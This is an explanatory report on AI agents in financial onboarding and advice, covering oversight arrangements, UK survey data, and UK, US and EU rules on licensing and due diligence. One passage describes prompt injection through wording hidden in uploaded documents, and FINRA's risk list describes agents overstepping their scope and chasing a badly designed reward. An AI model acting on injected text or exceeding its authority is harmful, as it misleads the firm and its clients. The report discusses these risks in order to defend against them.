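# Autonomous AI agents in client onboarding and financial advice: logging, human approval and the limits of oversight

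## What client-facing AI agents do and how far they act alone

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, without a person specifying each step. Banks, brokers, insurers and financial advisers have mostly used agents internally, to help write code and handle office tasks. Some firms now also use them for client-facing work, such as opening accounts, drafting financial plans and writing to customers. Firms have regulatory duties in all of this client-facing work, whether an employee or an agent does it, so it matters how much an agent does before a person checks it.

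A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text in reply to text. A chatbot uses such a model to answer each message a customer types, then does nothing more until the customer types again. An agent can take several steps without waiting for another message, such as looking up the customer's account, filling in the form and sending the confirmation.

Fixed-rule automation is much older than either and can also act, but a programmer wrote every branch in advance. If the rule is to reject an application when the address on the form differs from the one on the utility bill, the software will reject someone who moved house last week. An agent that meets the same mismatch may request a second document, check another register or pass the case to a member of staff, although nobody at the firm specified that sequence beforehand. Firms want agents for this flexibility,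 but it also makes them harder to supervise, because a manager cannot read the code to learn what the agent will do with the next odd case.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's article for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, also defines agents by the absence of predefined rules. Ruppert adds that agents lack an employee's tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability on which ordinary supervision depends. He defines them as working "without human intervention", which is stricter than common usage, but later describes agents under varying degrees of oversight. In the survey described below, UK regulators count systems that only recommend an action to a person as agents. A client or regulator therefore cannot tell from the word "agent" alone whether anyone approves what the system does.

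### One cycle of an agent's work

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for an investment account, and the firm instructs its agent to prepare her application for a decision. The model generates a plan to read the form, verify the passport, screen her name against sanctions lists, assign a risk rating, and then either open the account or refer the case.

The agent then makes a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as a sanctions database, the account ledger or the email server. Here, it requests a search of the sanctions database for the applicant's name and date of birth. The model generates a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the values to send, and conventional software, not the model, sends the request and returns the result. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next step. If the result is one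 possible match, with the same name but a different year of birth, the next step might be a call for the passport scan to compare the two dates. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final output or reaches a limit the firm has set.

Conventional software executes every tool call an agent makes, so the firm can add controls there that do not depend on the model's judgement. The firm can withhold a tool altogether. For example, an agent without write access to the ledger cannot open an account, even if it plans to. The firm can also create an approval point, where the software holds a call until a named person agrees to it.

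Errors also carry forward through the cycle. If the model wrongly dismisses the sanctions match, the risk rating rests on that mistake, but the final summary may still look orderly. A reviewer who sees only the last step is therefore checking a result that depends on all the earlier ones. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task finishes without error about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and some later steps catch earlier mistakes.

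### Onboarding, advice and messages

Onboarding is everything between a person's application and a usable account, including identity checks and risk rating. Much of it is customer due diligence, the checks that anti-money-laundering law requires on who a client is and what risk they pose. An agent doing this work mostly reads documents, company registers and screening results. The step with consequences comes near the end, when a person or a system opens the account or rejects the applicant.

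An agent that produces a plan or recommendation collects details of the client's income, holdings and goals, runs projections and drafts advice. Its output is a document, so no money moves until somebody acts on it. Faults are hard to spot, though, because a recommendation that is wrong for the client can read as fluently as a good one, and the loss may take years to appear.

Messaging a customer covers answering questions, sending reminders, requesting missing documents and giving notice about fees or products. The tool call goes to the email server or chat window and takes effect at once. Once a customer has read a message, the firm can correct it but cannot take it back. Most single messages matter little, but an agent can repeat the same mistake in a great many of them.

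These categories overlap in practice. Ruppert reports that brokers are beginning to explore several types of agent, including "conversational agents", which work out what a user wants and then execute tasks across several systems. A chat about a change of address can end in a change to the account. The type closest to onboarding is his "process automation" agents, which coordinate actions across systems with minimal human intervention. His list has no separate entry for advice.

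### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three arrangements describe where people stand in relation to the agent. (The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has a fuller list.)

With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action or decision before it takes effect. In the invented case, a compliance officer reads the file and either opens the account herself or clicks to let the agent open it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The agent opens the account, and the officer sees it on a screen with the day's other cases and can freeze it. With a *human in command*, people set the agent's goals and limits but do not review individual decisions. The firm might let the agent open accounts for UK residents with a low risk rating and deposits under a certain sum, and then look only at monthly totals.

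One agent can work under all three arrangements. A firm might let it request missing documents freely, monitor it as it assigns risk ratings, and require approval before it refuses anyone. The labels also don't show how carefully people review the agent's work, since an officer who approves 300 files an hour still counts as in the loop with only 12 seconds for each file.

The main argument against requiring human approval for every action is volume. If a firm handled 1,000 applications a day with twelve tool calls in each, approving every call at thirty seconds apiece would take 100 hours of staff time daily, the full-time work of more than twelve people. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic, as the newsletter rationals reported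 in *Agents of Change, Indeed*. Banks and insurers had raised the same doubt at three roundtables in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. Those participants would have to pay for the approvals, so their view should carry somewhat less weight. Breeden's position gives her no such interest, and the staff time is hard to avoid for any agent that works at scale. These objections do not justify dropping approval for the few steps that matter most.

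### How far firms have gone

The most detailed evidence comes from the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the fourth survey of its kind. The Bank ran it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. In total, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year.

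The same firms reported how independently their agents work. The numbers of firms in the table are simple multiplication from the percentages.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Roughly how many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person approves certain actions | 22% | 23 |
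| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement ("broad autonomy") | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Newspapers and law firms have mostly quoted the 2% in the last row, which shows caution but rests on about two firms. The 46% for agents that execute within predefined rules is at least as important. These agents may well act without anyone approving the individual action, which puts them closer to "on the loop" or "in command" than to "in the loop". Reading the 2% as the share of firms whose agents ever act without prior approval would therefore underestimate the practice.

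Client-facing uses are a small part of AI agent use. DIGIT reported that office productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of full respondents used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even including plans for the coming year. Of these three uses, approving customer outcomes bears most directly on onboarding.

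These figures describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The respondents and the scope of the questions also changed after the 2024 survey, so any trend between the two surveys is uncertain. The firms reported on themselves. Firms with little AI to describe also had less reason to finish a long questionnaire about it, so the 105 respondents may well over-represent firms that are keen on AI. Large firms also weigh heavily in some of the results. The top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

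Global figures are lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) draws on 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. Of these, 203 are fintechs (technology-led financial companies), 149 are traditional institutions, and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. Among the industry respondents, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. If "deployed" in the UK survey means something beyond a pilot, the fair comparison for the UK's 80% is the 23% rather than the 52%.

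Differences in wording probably explain more of the gap between the two surveys than the mix of firms does. The UK regulators counted a firm as soon as it had deployed any agent, including one that recommends actions to staff or helps programmers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had firms place their adoption of agentic AI on a scale of stages, and a bank with one coding agent might well call that a pilot. The mix of firms should have made the UK figure lower, because the UK sample had more banks and insurers, and in the Cambridge data traditional institutions were behind fintechs, at 45% to 57%. Timing also contributes, since the two publications are six months apart in a fast-moving field, as does the likely tilt of the UK sample towards keen adopters. How much each of these contributes is unknown.

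In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 74% of industry respondents had AI-powered customer support at pilot stage or beyond. That category can include any chatbot that answers questions, so the figure does not measure how many firms let an agent act for a customer.

A third survey seems to contradict the British one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. Much of the conflict may come from how "autonomy" is defined. In the UK survey, 46% of respondents had agents acting within rules, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. If "autonomy" covers any agent that carries out some actions itself, between 46% and 70% of respondents had autonomous agents, depending on how far those groups overlap. Among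 the 80% of respondents with any agents, the share is between 58% and 88%, and the top of that range is not far from the Alliance's 93%.

Firms monitor agents less often than they approve them for use. DIGIT reports that 94% of all UK respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Lewis Silkin likewise describes controls as stronger before deployment than after it. The monitoring figure covers all AI systems, not only agents. Even so, human-on-the-loop oversight depends on monitoring, and many of these firms would have to build that monitoring before they could rely on such oversight.

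### Announced plans and systems in use

Some banks have publicly discussed AI agents that they have not yet offered to customers. Reuters reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said in December 2025 they were working with the FCA as they prepared for trials with retail customers. Until then, banks had used the technology in the back office. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected early consumer applications to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. The three banks' preparations do not show that their agents work with real customers, and the banks may not yet have decided which steps their staff will approve.

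The October survey gives some idea of what followed across the market, though not at those three banks. About 17 firms, or 16% of respondents, had agents in customer communications, and roughly 19 more planned to add them, which would raise the share to 34%. Applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its sandbox, where firms test products under the regulator's supervision, rose by roughly half in a year and included several pilots of agents that make payments, according to Legal 500. In November the FCA said firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, as The Paypers reported in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

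The FCA's examples of good practice show some of how firms divide work between AI and staff in systems already in use. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes one firm, which the regulator did not name, that keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need extra support from human advisers. The chatbot handles routine conversations and advisers take on the harder ones, but a customer reaches an adviser only if the chatbot flags them.

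The firmest limit that named institutions have set is on trading. At JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, people still make the decision to buy or sell, whatever part AI plays in the preparation, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. A trade commits money immediately, so it is an obvious decision to leave to a person. A refused application or a misleading message can also harm a client, but the firms' public statements are much less specific about who must approve refusals and messages first.

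## Who is responsible for the agent and when it needs a licence

In the United Kingdom and the United States, a regulated firm that uses an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does. It is less clear which person inside the firm is responsible, and firms have said little in public about which employee must approve a refusal or a message to a customer. It is also less clear when a business without a licence needs one because its agent has started to act for customers.

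### Why an agent cannot hold a licence

Regulators grant financial licences to persons, meaning human beings and organisations that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, prohibits any person from carrying on a regulated activity in the country, such as giving personal investment advice, without authorisation or an exemption. An AI agent is not a person in this sense, so it cannot apply for authorisation or breach the prohibition, but the business that uses it can.

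Regulators enforce duties by fining firms, ordering compensation and banning individuals from the industry, but an agent has no money or career to lose. *AI agent agency*, a position paper on the limits of treating AI systems like human agents, argues that the threat of liability or a damaged reputation cannot directly correct an AI system's behaviour. The threat can still influence the people who choose the agent's tools and limits, which is also a good practical argument for keeping the duty with them.

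The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in law it means someone who acts for another person, the principal, and owes that person defined duties such as loyalty. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that most laws on delegation presume that both sides have legal standing. A bank that hands account opening to a software system has used a tool, and the result is the bank's own act.

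*Law-Following AI* proposes changing this by placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, about as broad as those that humans have. One of the main risks it discusses is a government staffed by AI systems that carry out unlawful orders. Such duties might push developers to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, which would be useful in a bank too. But a badly advised client still could not claim compensation from the agent, so the firm would still have to answer for the loss.

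### The firm and its senior managers

The FCA holds UK firms responsible for AI regardless of how they obtained it. Its October 2026 examples of good practice cover tools that a firm develops in-house, buys from a third party, receives as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

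Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals can be held responsible as well as the firm. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities setting out the part of the business he or she runs. Under section 66A of the 2000 Act, the FCA can act against a senior manager if it can prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity where this happened, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA can also act against a manager who personally breaks its conduct rules, for example by failing to use due skill, care and diligence, even if the firm has broken no requirement. It fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, on this basis in 2018.

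A manager is therefore not automatically liable for an agent's mistake. If an onboarding agent wrongly rejects 400 applicants after a supplier changes the underlying model, the firm may have broken the rules regardless of what the manager knew. Her own liability depends on what she did beforehand, such as asking what the agent could do without approval, having staff retest it after changes, and giving them a way to report problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA said in November 2026 that reasonable steps include understanding the risks that AI creates, overseeing it effectively, and matching controls and escalation arrangements to those risks. The FCA's sanctions include fines, public censure, prosecution and bans on individuals.

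The regime has no separate post for AI, so an agent may fall under several managers. For an onboarding agent, one manager might run retail banking, another technology and a third the anti-money-laundering checks. Unless they agree before launch who is responsible for what, each may assume that another has tested the agent. The FCA has seen some firms deploy AI tools before they had clear governance, which left staff with no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that these firms still had gaps in accountability after they tried to add governance later.

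### Supervision under FINRA Rule 3110

In the United States, FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must write down its procedures and designate principals, who are registered supervisors, for each type of business, but it keeps final responsibility.

The rule's text covers the supervision of "associated persons", broadly the people who work for the firm, and an agent is not one of them. This does not create a loophole, because FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance updated for 2026, describes the regulator's rules as technologically neutral and says they continue to apply when firms use generative AI. The natural reading is that a principal who supervises account opening also supervises the agent that does part of it.

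FINRA's Rule 3110 covers the firm's supervisory system, whereas the UK regime covers the conduct of individual managers. FINRA can find that the system itself breaches the rule even if no customer has lost money, so a US broker has reason to worry about a poorly supervised agent before the agent makes a mistake.

FINRA lists these risks for agents (the onboarding examples are hypothetical):

- **Autonomy.** The agent acts without a person validating or approving the action.
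- **Scope and authority.** It goes beyond what the user intended or allowed. Told to collect missing documents, it also changes the client's address.
- **Auditability and transparency.** Long chains of reasoning make an outcome hard to trace or explain.
- **Data sensitivity.** It stores, discloses or misuses confidential information, perhaps by putting a passport number into a web search.
- **Domain knowledge.** A general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry, and might treat a family trust as an individual.
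- **Rewards and reinforcement.** A badly designed reward leads the agent to pursue the wrong result, such as the most accounts opened per hour.
- **The ordinary risks of generative AI.** Bias, invented facts and privacy failures all remain.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA's suggestions set no thresholds, so a small broker can scale its controls to its business but can't be sure in advance that an examiner will find them reasonable. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) is firmer. It advises US companies to build authority limits, human oversight, logs and security controls into the agent from the start, because it is too late to add them once a lawsuit or investigation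 has begun.

### When a vendor supplies the agent

A firm that buys its agent keeps the same duties. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models. FINRA has also reminded brokers that they must still supervise work they outsource.

The vendor usually knows far more about the agent than the firm does. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, third-party products made up 39% of reported AI systems but 53% of those that firms considered highly material. For the highly material ones, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and concluded that assessing a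 supplier's AI against a firm's own risk framework is a "challenge". If the agent failed, a senior manager might therefore have little evidence of having taken reasonable steps beyond having read what the vendor wrote about its own product.

The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that the firm's contract with the vendor specify which data and systems the agent may use, which actions need confirmation, what records each party can see, who can suspend a feature and who pays to correct errors. It also recommends terms on updates, which probably deserve the most attention because a vendor with a general right to update the service might remove a confirmation step overnight. The firm would then be responsible for an agent with more autonomy than its managers had approved.

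### Activities that may need authorisation

Vendors can also need their own licences. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA released it on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK. Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta says can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online. The FCA named no company, but CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that the FCA said calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from financial regulation.

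Whether an agent needs a licence depends on the activity it performs. The Paypers gives the FCA's list of activities that may require authorisation. The examples in the second column are hypothetical.

| Activity on the FCA's list | How an agent might come to perform it |
|---|---|
| Payment services | It sends money from the user's account to pay a bill |
| Financial promotions | It urges the user to open a particular investment account |
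| "Authorised information services" | It gathers balances from the user's accounts at several banks |
| Credit broking or intermediation | It finds a loan and submits the application |
| Financial advice | It recommends that this user buy a particular fund |

The third entry probably refers to what UK law calls account information services, which collect data from a customer's payment accounts. Onboarding is not on the list. A bank whose agent checks passports is doing work that its licence already requires, and a vendor that only supplies the checking software does not normally need a licence.

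An update can make a product subject to regulation. The Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps users understand their household spending and later starts to recommend credit products or help with applications, which may make its provider a credit broker. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence under the 2000 Act, and customers can often get out of the resulting agreements and recover their money. A licence covers only specified activities, so a licensed payments firm needs a further permission if its agent begins to recommend funds.

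The FCA also expects regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". Because a general AI policy would show little of this, a firm using an onboarding agent would do better to provide a list of the tools the agent can call, the approval point for each sensitive call, and the results of a test in which the sanctions database stopped responding.

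### Customers who send their own agents

The customer may also use an agent. She might ask the assistant on her phone to find a savings account and apply for it, in which case the bank's onboarding agent would be dealing with another agent. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what consents the customer has given, what the agent may do and how she can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow.

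Firms have no common method for the first of these tasks. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, describes identity and delegated authority as building blocks that agents need. Its proposal includes separate digital identities for the person and the agent, so that a firm can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the UK has no legal definition of agent identity, and Mills expects the market to produce standards that may not work together. Payment rules are another obstacle because they assume that a person approves each payment. Until a standard exists, a cautious firm could ask customers to confirm important instructions in the firm's own app. This is less convenient, but it gives the firm evidence from a channel it controls.

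Under US law, the firm might have to undo a transaction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law on electronic contracts that most states have adopted. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* argues that the Act could in some circumstances let a customer reverse a purchase and recover the excess if her agent spends more than the agreed limit.

It is unclear how soon firms will have to deal with many of these agents. Muse had more than 10 million downloads within about two months of its US launch in September 2026, but surveys of shoppers suggest slower adoption. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports one in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order. Both findings can be true, because downloading an assistant is a much smaller commitment than letting it move savings.

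### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing frameworks such as the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, the UK rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Industry broadly agrees. UK Finance, the banking trade body, opposed premature new rules for agents in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), and Mills reports that no firm argued for a change to the accountability model for senior managers. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but their support for the existing regime is more credible because they did not use the review to ask for lighter personal liability.

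They agree on which rules apply but leave open what those rules require. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, another industry submission, asked for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the managers' regime apply where supply chains are complex and involve unregulated technology providers. The "reasonable steps" requirement certainly applies to a manager with an onboarding agent, but it does not specify how many of the agent's files she should check.

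Mills also concludes that the framework does not need replacing, but he expects it to come under strain as people hand over more of the work. Freshfields (2026) identifies this shift from assistance to delegation as the review's central insight. Mills describes the shift by how the person's role changes. An operator uses AI as a tool, while a collaborator plans and acts with it. When the AI is a "consultant", it recommends and the person decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, which is the human in the loop of the previous section. An observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits, which is close to the human on the loop.

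In his view, existing rules work well for the first three roles, and difficulties begin with the approver and the observer. UK financial regulation assumes that people make decisions, people approve them and named individuals answer for them. The problem is clearest with consent. A client who ticks a box in January has not agreed in detail to the thousands of small decisions an agent may make by October, and may lose money before she notices any of them. The firm will struggle to show that she understood what was happening. Accountability also becomes harder to trace when the model keeps changing and several suppliers contribute to it.

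Much of this is a forecast for the years to 2030. There is little experience to test it against, because only about two firms in the UK survey reported broad autonomy. The point about consent is still persuasive, because it depends on how often an agent acts and would hold even if every decision were competent.

Mills made seven recommendations, including that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt its frameworks. The Paypers reports that the FCA is building six of them into its current work, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on further consultation. The FCA chose not to create the public tool for financial guidance that Mills suggested.

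The UK's other digital regulators have taken a similar position. In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators, published its first paper on the subject, *The Future of Agentic AI*, to encourage debate. The paper called for auditable records and human involvement beyond rubber-stamping, but it expressly did not represent policy, as Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* notes.

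By autumn the regulators were more definite. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers personal agents and confirms that existing law applies to them. An agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) said it expects businesses that bring such agents to market to approach regulators early, meet the applicable requirements before launch and reassess the product when it changes. These documents settle who is responsible when an identifiable organisation deploys an agent for a regulated purpose, but they are less helpful when several agents from different companies contribute to one bad outcome.

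### General-purpose chatbots

The clearest gap concerns tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Around 26% of UK adults trust them for financial advice, according to research for the Mills Review. Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's advice. Someone who loses money on a licensed adviser's unsuitable recommendation can complain to the firm and then to an ombudsman. These options may not exist if the recommendation came from a chatbot, although ordinary consumer law may sometimes help.

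Whether these tools fall outside regulation depends partly on what they produce. A business usually needs a licence to make a personal recommendation, but not to give general information. A chatbot that names a fund after a user has shared their salary, debts and plans is hard to classify, and the FCA accepts that personalised context makes the legal analysis complex. It has also asked AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers, which may help users understand that they have no protection but do not provide any.

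Licensed firms complain that they cannot offer such personalised help, while unregulated platforms have similar influence without similar duties. Mills takes the complaint seriously, but he also sees a drawback to restricting the chatbots. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional advice, and for many of the rest a chatbot may be the only source of help tailored to their finances. He recommends that the FCA complete a review of general-purpose tools within three to six months of his July 2026 report, then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary of regulation or change nothing.

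He also wants the FCA to consider asking for stronger powers. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not yet asking for any. Rathi said the boundary might eventually have to move for AI and advice, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. The FCA cannot close the gap alone, because the Treasury defines which activities need a licence.

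### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems whose intended use it classes as high-risk. These duties cover logs and human oversight, among other things. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes two that are specific to private finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Investment advice and onboarding are not on the list, so an agent that drafts a pension plan or screens an applicant against sanctions lists is not high-risk for that reason alone. Comparing an applicant's face with her passport photograph does not make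 the agent high-risk either, if the only purpose is to confirm that she is who she claims to be.

An onboarding agent can still fall within the high-risk list if the new account comes with an overdraft and the agent scores the applicant for it, because that scoring is a credit assessment. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, such as sorting documents for an employee, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Even when an agent is not high-risk, advice and onboarding remain subject to the Union's investment and anti-money-laundering laws.

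The duties for these listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a package of amendments (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date covers credit scoring and insurance pricing, and the second covers AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws.

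Classification by intended use works better for a credit-scoring program than for an agent with many tools. A bank might buy a general office agent, which is not high-risk, and then instruct it to assess loan applicants. Under the Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, so the bank could acquire those duties by writing a new instruction, possibly without its legal department knowing.

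### One agent, three operators

A hypothetical agent reads a UK client's bank and pension data, recommends that she move £20,000 from savings into a named fund, and places the order with a broker.

If a licensed advisory firm runs the agent, the recommendation is the firm's own. The firm must make sure that the advice is suitable and that its licence covers arranging the purchase as well as recommending it. A senior manager is accountable for the part of the business that uses the agent. If a vendor's faulty update caused the bad recommendation, the client still complains to the firm, which compensates her and then tries to recover the money from the vendor under their contract.

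If the vendor sells the agent directly to the public by subscription, it is in the business of recommending particular investments to particular people and arranging the purchases. It very likely needs authorisation for both activities, whatever its terms of service call the product. It might avoid this by removing the recommendation and ordering functions and showing only general information about funds, or by selling the software only to licensed advisers, who would then give the advice in their own names. In the United States, a business that advises others about securities for payment must generally register as an investment adviser, so the vendor would face much the same choice there.

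In the last version, the client connects a general-purpose assistant to her own accounts. She needs no licence to invest her own money. The assistant's provider may need one, depending on how closely the output resembles personal advice and what the assistant does with the order. Only the broker that receives the order certainly has a licence, and it did not recommend the fund. If the fund loses value, the client may have nobody to hold responsible for the recommendation. If the assistant orders £200,000 instead of £20,000, she and the broker will argue about whether she authorised the purchase. The broker will find it hard to show that she authorised it if it never asked about the assistant's spending limit.

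## Onboarding a client with an agent

Before a bank or broker opens an account, it must establish who the client is, who owns the client if it is a company, and how high the risk of money laundering is. An agent can do most of this work, from reading the application form to recommending acceptance or refusal, but the firm remains responsible for it.

In the United States, one rule covers identifying customers, and the Customer Due Diligence Rule of 2016 covers the owners of corporate customers and the firm's understanding of the relationship. UK firms follow the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. EU firms still follow national laws, but *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace most of them for these checks from 10 July 2027.

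Banks want to use agents for onboarding largely because the process is slow. According to Risk.net's *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, JP Morgan was building an agent-based system that it expected to shorten a process of up to five days to less than a minute. The bank made this forecast before launch, and it concerned speed rather than errors. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) mentions faster and more accurate customer checks, but this is also based on financial institutions' own reports.

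### Collecting the applicant's data

The agent reads the form and the uploaded documents, copies the details into set fields and asks for any missing information. A US bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number, such as a Social Security number, before it opens an account. The EU regulation adds place of birth and all nationalities, among other items. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has consulted on more detailed standards. The UK regulations require a firm to identify the customer but do not list which details it must collect for individuals.

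If the agent copies a date of birth of 3 April as 4 March, the sanctions check will later use the wrong date. Conventional software can catch some copying errors, because the printed code at the foot of a passport contains check digits that expose most misread numbers. The firm should also keep the document image next to the extracted fields, so that a reviewer can see whether the applicant or the agent made the mistake.

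Uploaded files also carry a risk that older form-reading software did not have. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the text of a document as the same kind of input, so wording hidden in a bank statement may influence the model as if the firm had written it. The safest defence is to limit what the model can do after reading the file. For example, the firm can use a separate model with no tools to extract the fields, and conventional software to block the opening of any account until the sanctions database has returned a result.

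This kind of manipulation leaves traces in the event log, the time-stamped record of each input, tool call, output and approval. The agent may skip a tool call it makes in every similar case, or its summary may describe a check as passed when no tool call carried it out.

### Verifying identity

A firm verifies an applicant's identity by comparing their claims with evidence from another source. The UK regulations require documents or information from a reliable source that is independent of the customer. A US bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, and it must have written procedures for cases where it cannot. The EU regulation allows either an identity document, backed by independent sources where relevant, or an electronic identity that meets set security levels.

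An agent usually calls a specialised tool that examines the passport image and compares the photograph with a selfie. A forged passport can get through if the tool misses it, or if the tool flags it and the agent dismisses the warning, perhaps by blaming a distorted hologram on poor lighting. Staff can tell the two cases apart from the log, because only the second leaves a warning followed by the agent's reason for dismissing it. If the tool missed the forgery, the file may look normal, and staff are more likely to discover it by finding the same photograph or document number in another application.

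An agent that checks identity documents can accept a forgery, which gives a criminal an account in someone else's name, or reject a genuine passport, which denies an honest person an account. Little public evidence shows how often language models make either mistake. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, notes that studies of such models in live document processing used proprietary data, which outsiders cannot check. A firm would do well to test the agent on sample forgeries before relying on it.

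Firms must normally verify identity before the relationship begins, but the EU regulation lets a bank open the account earlier if it blocks all transactions until it has verified the customer and any beneficial owners. This suits onboarding by an agent fairly well, because a reviewer can still correct the agent's mistakes before any money moves.

### Finding beneficial owners

A corporate client has beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), a firm in the United States must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the client, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it. The EU regulation also starts at 25%, but the UK regulations count only holdings above 25%. If four siblings each own a quarter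 of a company, a US bank must identify all four as owners, whereas a UK bank would identify none of them from their shares alone and must look at who controls the company in other ways. An agent that serves an international group therefore needs the right threshold for each office.

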